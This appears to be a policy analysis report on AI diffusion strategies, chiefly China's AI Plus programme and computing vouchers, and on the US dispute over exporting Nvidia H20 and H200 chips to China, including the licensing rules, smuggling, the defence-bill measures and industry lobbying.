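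Provinces then adapt the plans to their own industries. Shandong has picked six stages of manufacturing and 18 types of high-value use, according to *从“用得上”到“用得好” “人工智能+”加速规模化落地* (李, 2026). The NDRC wants to start with work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting, such as mining and disaster relief. This is sensible because the benefits are easy to see and few people will want to keep the old way of working.

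Beijing can push adoption more directly through state-owned companies. The agency that supervises the largest of them has published about 100 model uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). At the steelmaker China Baowu, an AI system controls a furnace from preparing the ingredients to removing the slag. The system brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, a small sum for a company with annual revenue in the hundreds of billions.

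Call-and-response wastes a lot of money, but Sheehan thinks it has worked before. He followed Internet Plus and the 2017 national AI plan closely and believes both had a real effect. He grants, though, that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from growth already under way.

Sheehan doubts that the conditions for success still hold. China's fiscal revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, partly because local governments were selling less land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Adoption is also harder this time, because a factory that wants AI in its production process needs skilled staff or a specialised supplier, whereas a restaurant could join a payment app in an afternoon. Sheehan's best argument against his own doubts is that the richest places, such as Shanghai and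 Shenzhen, still have money, and that private firms will copy whatever works there.

### Vouchers for computing

Many Chinese cities now offer companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills. Huxiu's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026) gives these figures:

| Place | Vouchers offered | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan a year (about $90 million) | |
| Guiyang | 140 million yuan | Cover up to 30 percent of a firm's computing costs |
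| Wuhan | 100 million yuan | Open to firms, universities and one-person businesses |
| Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan | 20 million yuan a year | Half for computing, half for model use |

These are the sums governments offered, and Huxiu doesn't report how much firms redeemed. Some firms that need help can't apply. To get a computing voucher in Jiang'an, a company needs at least 5 million yuan in annual revenue or 20 employees, which excludes most start-ups with fewer than ten people. Vouchers for raw computing are also of little use to the many AI companies that spend most of their money on access to models.

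The vouchers usually work only on a local computing platform. Suppose a firm spends 1 million yuan a year on a commercial cloud, and a voucher would save it 300,000. If adapting its software to the local platform costs 400,000 yuan, switching would leave the firm 100,000 yuan worse off in the first year. Huxiu also reports that local auditors have warned that companies could inflate their usage to claim more subsidy.

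Even without fraud, a voucher can be expensive because the city also subsidises computing that firms would have bought anyway. If firms would have spent 100 million yuan without help, and a 30 percent voucher raises their purchases to 120 million, the city pays 36 million for 20 million of extra computing, or 1.8 yuan for each additional yuan of use.

Cities expect state-owned computing centres to charge low prices to attract businesses, so the centres bear some of the cost. The manager of one centre said it could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. A city's published voucher budget can therefore understate what the policy costs the public.

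### Data, trials and training

Subsidised computing doesn't help much if a firm lacks suitable data. China's National Data Administration has a plan for building high-quality industry datasets, which *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (Yang) describes as an attempt to improve the supply of "fuel" for AI. The *People's Daily* article *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (吴, 2026) reports that the country had more than 126,000 such datasets by August 2026. This total has the same weakness as the device target, since an agency can publish a dataset that no company uses.

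China has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI in realistic conditions and turn what works into shared standards. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported on 1 December that one in Jinan specialises in industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. Such bases help small firms, which can't easily afford a failed experiment. The State Council also wants rules that allow for trial and error, which could matter a great deal in state-owned companies if managers fear blame for failed projects.

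The State Council promises AI education at every level, and some universities have gone further. The University of Science and Technology of China offers every student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026). That is far more text than anyone could read in a day, so the allowance is almost useless as a measure of how much people use or learn.

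### What AI Plus has achieved

The NDRC's main figure is AI penetration of more than 80 percent in China's key industries. Neither Xinhua nor the *People's Daily* explains how the agency calculated this, so the figure may include any firm with a single AI project.

Workplace surveys also find high rates of AI use. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 4 December reports that 97.5 percent of professionals in a survey run partly by the recruitment site Zhaopin used AI every week, up 19.3 percentage points in a year. Another recruitment company, 51job, found that nearly 95 percent of firms had introduced AI, but only some had built it into their business processes (索, 2026, *2026企业AI应用调查显示：近95%已引入，业务流程成深度应用“分水岭”*). Users of recruitment sites are probably more likely to work in offices than the average Chinese worker. The Wire China (2026) reported early in the year that adoption in China was still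 significantly lower than in the United States.

Returns on AI have been less impressive than its adoption. *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (Yicai Global, 2026) summarises a survey of 205 executives by Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong. The share of companies using AI in production rose from 56 to 64 percent in a year, but 49 percent of the executives said returns were below expectations. Companies mostly expected a return of 10 to 25 percent, but more often got less than 10 percent. Sixty percent had no systematic way to measure the value of AI, so the reported returns are partly guesswork.

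A larger survey, by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, had similar results. It covered more than 2,000 industrial firms in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Caixin's *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* (2026) reports that spending on AI rose slowly, smaller firms made limited progress, and positive feedback from users declined. The decline could mean that early enthusiasm is wearing off, or that firms have moved on to harder uses.

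China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's research centre, as saying that the limits of AI models aren't the main obstacle in manufacturing, which supports the diffusion-centric view. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, every production line is different, and the projects cost a lot. Yang also expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. So AI Plus could raise GDP for a few years through construction alone, before it makes the typical factory more productive.

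These surveys describe firms that use AI, but they can't show how many would have adopted it without AI Plus. Jiang'an's voucher rules offer one way to find out. Among firms with less than 5 million yuan in revenue, those with 20 or 21 employees qualify and those with 18 or 19 don't, but the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the qualifying firms later produced more per worker, the vouchers would be the likely reason. Arcesati also suggests judging the programme by output per worker in each industry instead of by the number of robots installed. The data should be feasible to collect, since a local team from the national statistics bureau has already surveyed 200 manufacturers in Hefei about AI (魏, 2026).

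In June 2026, two of China's national agencies set a target of putting about 10,000 humanoid robots to work by the end of the year. One manufacturer, AgiBot, shipped more than 8,600 in the first half of the year, according to Xinhua's *人工智能+”行动全面实施 智能经济打开增长新空间* (2026). Officials may well meet the target, but a robot that a factory shows to visitors counts towards it as much as one that replaces a night shift.

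### Buying AI for public offices

The American government relies less on national targets. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House blamed slow adoption mainly on large, established organisations rather than a shortage of AI tools. It recommended better training for workers and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test AI under relaxed rules. Unlike China's device target, the plan also calls for measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, through projects in fields such as health care and agriculture.

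The plan was more specific about the government's own staff, calling for agencies to give advanced language models to every employee whose work could benefit. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic offered Claude on similar terms, and Google charged 47 cents. These deals removed price as an obstacle but didn't ensure that employees would use the models. They also gave the companies a year to make themselves hard to replace before agencies had to pay a normal price.

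Military contracts show a different gap between announcements and spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department could honour the contracts and spend far less.

In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller, more closely evaluated pilot in the same months. Its staff also liked the assistant and said it saved time, but the evaluators found no evidence that the department had become more productive.

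The two British results are compatible, because a department gains from an official finishing a memo 26 minutes early only if the official uses the time for something useful. Both pilots lasted about three months and used models that are now two years old, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They are still more informative than a count of licences, because they covered what people did with the tool.

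### When the public pushes back

South Korea ranks high in AI use, but it had one of the clearest failures of a fast rollout. Its government introduced AI textbooks in schools in March 2025. Parents worried about screen time, and teachers complained of errors and extra work. In August, after publishers had already paid to develop the books, the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks and made them optional supplementary material.

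In September 2026 the two largest American school districts also restricted AI. According to Education Week, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These decisions limit national policy, because Washington can recommend AI training but local districts run the schools. They may not slow adoption much in the long run, since a 12-year-old in New York can still learn to use AI at 18. A badly designed rollout could hurt adoption for longer if it turns parents and teachers against the technology.

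China's leaders also have to consider public opinion. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and Sheehan had heard that the NDRC was increasingly worried about unemployment. In the AI Plus document, the State Council called for assessments of the risk to jobs and for more innovation in fields that create jobs. In the Deloitte survey, 65 percent of executives expected to need fewer junior employees. If they are right, wider adoption could make the programme less popular.

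### What middle powers can choose

Wide adoption can make a country without a frontier developer dependent on foreign suppliers. The European Commission tried to address this in its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which encourages public bodies to consider European and open-source products. The Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes.

That sum is also small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site alone will cost more than ten times as much and still be far smaller than Colossus 2. A middle power could afford one such site if it gave up much else, but it would also need researchers, electricity and a new generation of chips every few years.

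For most middle powers, diffusion is the only strategy they can start on their own. A few have other options, such as the Netherlands with ASML, or the Gulf states with money and electricity to trade for chips. Several countries could also pool their money to build a frontier developer, but joint projects take years to organise, and the countries would have to agree on where to put the developer and who controls the model.

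Governments still have a lot of control over how they adopt AI. Hospitals can run open-weight models on their own servers, which protects them from dependence on a supplier at least until the hardware needs replacing. A government can write contracts that let it move its data, and it can regularly test whether a second supplier could take over. These precautions cost money and may slow adoption a little, but they make dependence much less dangerous.

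Adoption programmes would not protect a middle power if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage. A country of 50 million people can't do much about that danger alone, however it spends its AI budget. It can try to keep close ties with an ally at the frontier and press the leading states for safety agreements. It can do both without delaying the use of AI in its own hospitals and factories.

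## The dispute over selling downgraded Nvidia chips to China

AI Plus needs chips to run its models, and China can't make nearly enough of them. Nvidia wants to sell it more. Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China their best AI chips, and Nvidia has designed weaker ones that fall just below the limits. People in Washington who all want to stay ahead of China disagree sharply about these sales. Some think the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Others think they give China computing power, which is what it lacks most.

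### How the rules rate a chip

American export rules rate a chip mainly by its *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do in their specifications. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence.

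Nvidia designed the H20 for China. By the company's specifications, it can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip can do twice as many operations a second on them (296 × 8 = 2,368). The H200, which Nvidia designed for other markets, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

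The rules also use *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get round the limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips. A lower tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 2.9. It narrowly misses both tests, almost certainly by design.

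The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted these measures in October 2023 because its 2022 rules had worked badly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it agreed with companies that the old formula was ambiguous, since the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". It also wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

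### Why a slow chip can still be useful

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 gigabytes in total. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 2,100 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time.

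| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | 48 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | 6,000 | 86 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 for a single user, though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. The advantage disappears on a busy service, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users at once. In this example, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at nearly 300. Training is also mostly arithmetic, and a hundred H20s have the arithmetic capacity of about 15 H100s, though they have the memory bandwidth of about 119.

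The H20 is good at running models but poor at training them, so it mostly helps a country spread AI. Someone with the diffusion-centric view therefore has more reason to worry about it than someone who cares only about the frontier. But this difference shrinks if AI takes over AI research, because a laboratory would then need chips to run its automated researchers.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. The administration left the published TPP limits unchanged. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and it wrote off $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

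The administration changed its mind in July. Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement was unusual, partly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

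Beijing was much less enthusiastic than Lutnick had hoped. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over claims that the H20 had a back door, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, roughly a hundredth of what it had sold before the April letter.

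Nvidia was meanwhile developing the B30A, a chip for China from its newer Blackwell generation. According to press reports, it would have half the computing power of the B300, then Nvidia's best chip. That would be roughly 7,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and a TPP of about 30,000, six times the limit and nearly twice the H200's. Trump said in August that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, but in November he said he would keep the most advanced chips for Americans.

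According to an analysis on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. Unlike the downgraded H20, the H200 is a full-strength chip, one generation old, with almost seven times the H20's total processing performance.

Selling older chips brings back something like the policy that the 2022 controls replaced. Jake Sullivan said that year that the old "sliding scale", which aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. Allowing H200 sales keeps China one generation behind in the chips it can legally buy, with licences limiting how many it can have.

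### The argument from dependence

President Trump said the policy would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Those reasons would apply to almost any export to China. The strategic argument comes from officials such as Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, who said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

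Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to rewrite that code for Huawei's. That leaves Huawei with fewer customers to find faults in its software and less money to develop its next chip. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and other countries may later buy the improved product. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of research.

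Companies made versions of this argument long before the H20. Some told the bureau in 2023 that American firms often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and that the controls had already significantly boosted China's own suppliers of materials. Officials accepted that Chinese firms might fill gaps in the market, but said they had aimed the controls at "key gateway items", which China needed but did not make.

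The claim that Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei depends on Chinese companies buying Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. Suppose these companies want 1,000 units of computing power in a year and Huawei can make 100. If Nvidia sells them 500, they have only 600 in total, so Huawei still sells everything it makes. Nvidia would have to sell more than 900 before Huawei lost any sales. This is close to the real situation, because a memory shortage limits Huawei's output whatever the demand.

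Supporters of sales have a better reply, which is that Nvidia's absence could be helping Huawei in the longer run, even while Huawei sells out every quarter. A company that expects years of unmet demand can charge high prices, borrow against future orders and build factories, and its customers will put up with bad software while it improves. These advantages don't appear in a single year's sales figures. But the Chinese government can give Huawei the same assurance of demand by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, and it has good reason to. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which must have made depending on American chips look risky.

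### The argument from compute

Opponents of the sales first point out how little computing power China has. The think tank IFP estimated in December 2025 that if the United States sold China no AI chips and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips Chinese companies would buy, and because counting operations on 4-bit numbers makes Blackwell chips look much better than the H200.

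Even at the top of that range, a single licensing decision would cause a large change. The bottom of the range assumes that Nvidia could make and sell China as many H200s as it wanted, which was never likely.

Opponents also worry that the chips would help the Chinese armed forces. Some companies told the bureau in 2023 that Chinese weapons mostly use older, Chinese-made chips, so controls on advanced chips would have little effect. Officials replied that China needs advanced chips for its most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them. They added that China's policy of merging military and civilian technology makes it hard to know which buyers are civilian.

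The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to stay ahead is less persuasive than the argument about dependence. For most of this period, Nvidia could sell nearly every advanced chip it could get made, so when it lost a Chinese customer it could often sell to an American one instead. When supply is that limited, each H200 made for China also uses some manufacturing capacity that could have served developers elsewhere, which opponents of the sales see as a second drawback.

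### Conditions on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, changed the licensing policy for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just within both limits and the B30A would far exceed the TPP limit, so officials evidently had particular products in mind. They also added the limit on memory bandwidth, which the H20 had shown was missing from the earlier rules.

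The exporter has to meet many conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The buyer can't be a military user or give one remote access, and the exporter has to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. A cloud company that receives the chips may not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name.

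The rule also caps total shipments to China, measured in TPP, at half of what American customers have bought since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, with about six times the computing power of Huawei's large site at Horinger. Because the cap counts past sales, China could in principle receive several years' allowance at once. After that, the allowance would grow only as Americans bought more of an ageing chip.

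Another, potentially much stricter condition requires the exporter to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. If American demand exceeds supply, a strict official could refuse nearly every application on those grounds, while a lenient one could accept the exporter's forecast and approve most of them. The condition could therefore support either side's policy, depending on who reviews the licences.

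The policy only covers chips shipped from the United States. A Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai can therefore apply under the new terms, while the same company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. One likely reason for this limit is tariff revenue. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance when it changed the policy. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government can charge a tariff on arrival without taxing an export.

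### What China bought

*Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that on the day the bureau published the rule, David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had figured out the American strategy. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

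That is still a lot of money, but it is about half of what the H20 alone brought in during early 2025, and Nvidia has grown enormously since. The low sales undercut both sides' arguments. Supporters expected China to become dependent, but the Chinese government saw the danger and resisted. China also did not get the large influx of compute that opponents expected.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. They rent them abroad, and some buy smuggled ones, which suggests that Huawei's chips are worse or scarcer. Chinese developers therefore depend on Nvidia, as Lutnick hoped, but this gives Washington less influence than he expected because the Chinese government is trying to end that dependence. Beijing may have decided to accept a few years of scarcity if China ends up with its own chip industry.

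Huawei's output since then counts against the short-run version of the dependence argument. Huawei has faced weak competition from Nvidia in China for well over a year, but its production is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Its production is limited by the supply of memory, which weaker competition did not increase.

The evidence on software is more favourable to the supporters. DeepSeek has got large models working on Chinese chips, and Meituan says it has too. Developers do this work when they can't count on Nvidia, and Lutnick and Sacks wanted to prevent it. Nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway. Chinese companies had begun preparing for a cut-off years before the H20 dispute, and Huawei would have sought their business in any case.

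### Smuggling and rented chips

Export licences only affect chips that companies sell openly. Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, was involved, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

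Both sides can use smuggling to support their case. Supporters of sales can argue that legal chips would undercut the smugglers, and that licensed sales at least come with a list of users. Opponents can answer that chips are smuggled because Chinese buyers are desperate for compute, which is a reason to close the gaps in the controls rather than sell more. The opponents have the stronger argument if enforcement is feasible, but chips are small, and officials would have to track hundreds of thousands of them through many countries.

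Nvidia has started to do some of this itself. It announced at the end of November that foreign companies that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

Renting is harder to stop because the chips never enter China. A Chinese developer sends its data to a computer in, say, Malaysia and gets a trained model back. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A week earlier, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions.

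This rule may affect China's frontier developers more than the H200 decision did, since Moonshot and others depend on rented chips. American policy had also become inconsistent. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could apply for a licence to install an H200 in China, subject to a laboratory test, a volume cap and a list of users, or it could rent a better chip abroad much more easily.

### What Congress did about it

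Members of Congress had been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president since 2025. That year Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks put a stronger measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

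The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were due to be included with it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy protested against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. China has reason to object even though it discourages its companies from buying American chips, because the MATCH Act would affect the machines it needs to make its own. Beijing has never wanted to do without those machines.

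The defence bill then met opposition unrelated to chips. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and Democrats blocked the Senate's version because they objected to the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

The chip measures became much more likely to pass in November, after reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information. He resigned as chief executive but returned 11 days later. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports. The episode raised fair questions about how well Nvidia and the government had enforced the rules, but it gave Congress no new evidence on whether legal sales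 slow Huawei.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the final text of the bill on 8 December, and that the House could vote within days. The text includes all three measures, but the bill still has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Five days before the text came out, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). The odds have probably improved now that all three are in the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending.

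The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration has already refused to sell Blackwell chips, and its January rule excludes anything so powerful, so the ban would mainly stop the president from changing his mind, for example as part of a trade deal. The 30-day window could matter more for the H200, if Nvidia tries to sell it to China again.

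The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced chips they send abroad, or to monitor their inventories. The final text would also make the department require licences for remote access, which had been the subject of a separate bill. This would put the policy behind November's rule into law, so that a later administration couldn't drop it as easily as Trump dropped the Diffusion Rule.

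The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment, chiefly from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators softened the bill so that servicing machines already in China would require American permission instead of being banned. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

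Of the three, the MATCH Act ought to be the easiest for the two sides to agree on. If the aim is to slow Huawei, denying it chipmaking machines does that directly and gives China no compute in the meantime. But the cost falls largely on allies, whose cooperation the United States needs. The Dutch toolmaker ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

### What would settle it

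Both sides could be right about the effects of the sales and still disagree, because the effects come at different times. Suppose the United States sells China 500 units of computing power a year for three years and then stops. Suppose also that the dependence argument is correct, and the sales cause Huawei to make 300 fewer units a year from the fourth year onward. China gains 1,500 units in the first three years and then loses 300 a year, so the losses take five years to cancel the gain.

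Someone who expects superintelligence within three to five years should therefore oppose the sales even if they do hold Huawei back, while someone who expects decades of competition could reasonably favour them if the effect on Huawei is real and lasting. The lead-centric and diffusion-centric views differ over timing in much the same way, but someone who expects AI to spread slowly might still not want China to have chips that are so good at running models.

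Supporters would have strong evidence that the sales hold Huawei back if Chinese companies that were free to buy either kind of chip kept choosing Nvidia's, and Huawei cut back its plans for new factories as a result. It would count heavily against them if Huawei kept expanding at the same rate while licensed chips turned up in the training clusters of DeepSeek or Moonshot, and Chinese models' average lag of seven months behind American ones began to shrink. Neither outcome has had a fair test, because China has never bought the H200 freely and in large numbers.

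If the defence bill becomes law this month, the ban on Blackwell sales will last until at least the middle of 2028, which would test whether keeping Nvidia out of China helps Huawei. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei that year. If Huawei has done far better than that, especially if it can make enough memory, supporters of sales can fairly argue that the ban helped it. If Huawei is about where Epoch expects, the ban will have done the United States little harm in that respect. The MATCH Act would make the result harder to interpret because it would hold Huawei back at the same time.

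## Who gains from each view

If the defence bill becomes law, Nvidia will be unable to sell Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and Anthropic's Chinese competitors will have less computing power. Each company argues that the chip policy that suits its business is also the best way to keep America ahead. Many others in this debate also have something to gain, including some who favour spreading AI widely.

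### Interests on both sides

Frontier developers can gain public money from the idea of a race. In 2024, a commission proposed to Congress a Manhattan Project-style programme that would give leading AI companies multi-year contracts. Limits on chips and distillation would handicap Chinese companies that sell similar models for less. The fear of falling behind is also a useful argument against regulation. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) quotes President Trump as refusing to "put on brakes for AI".

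Chip sellers want open markets, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Cloud and software companies gain when governments promote AI adoption. Microsoft sells AI assistants to public offices and also publishes the most widely quoted estimates of AI adoption by country.

One company can gain from both views. Microsoft, for example, stood to gain from wide AI adoption and from limits on China's access to chips. The Gain AI Act, which Congress dropped in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries under an arms embargo, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of AI chips, publicly supported the act, investingLive's *White House wants Congress to oppose export-restrictions targeting Nvidia chips to China* (2025) reported.

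Defence contractors and security agencies gain from a sense of threat because it brings them larger budgets. Their interest is harder to trace because agencies don't file lobbying disclosures and a contractor's filings may reveal little about its views on AI. Bloomberg Government found that Nvidia and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, use the same lobbying firm, but big lobbying firms often have clients who want different things. Agencies can also gain authority. The NSA reportedly asked AI companies to do cryptography research only in small teams that coordinate with it, which might make the country safer but would also give the agency more control.

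### Lobbying and campaign money

Each quarter, American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, published figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One published them for the second.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
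| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

These totals cover every subject a company raised, so they are a poor guide to how much it cares about China. Meta's lobbyists, for example, spent much of their time on children's safety and privacy. The trend in spending is more informative. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

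Campaign money is much larger. The Tech Oversight Project counts more than $190 million from the industry to super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, for the 2026 midterm elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour regulating AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI regulation, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Frontier developers evidently disagree about what regulation would do for them. In a New York race, groups linked to Anthropic spent heavily on Alex Bores, who lost after Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him.

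### Nvidia and the defence bill

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, the year Washington stopped its H20 sales. That was seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Nvidia spent $3.46 million of it in the first nine months, according to a shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors. That leaves about $1.4 million for the last quarter, when Congress dropped the Gain AI Act. The year's spending was about one ten-thousandth of Huang's estimate of the Chinese market, so lobbying could pay for itself even with very little chance of success.

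Nvidia (2026) disclosed another $1.29 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026. Its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and several White House offices. They raised the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on remote access to chips and the coming defence bill. Companies don't have to say on these forms whether they support or oppose a bill. But according to Mills, Politico reported on 29 September that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Both companies repeated the warning that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chipmaking.

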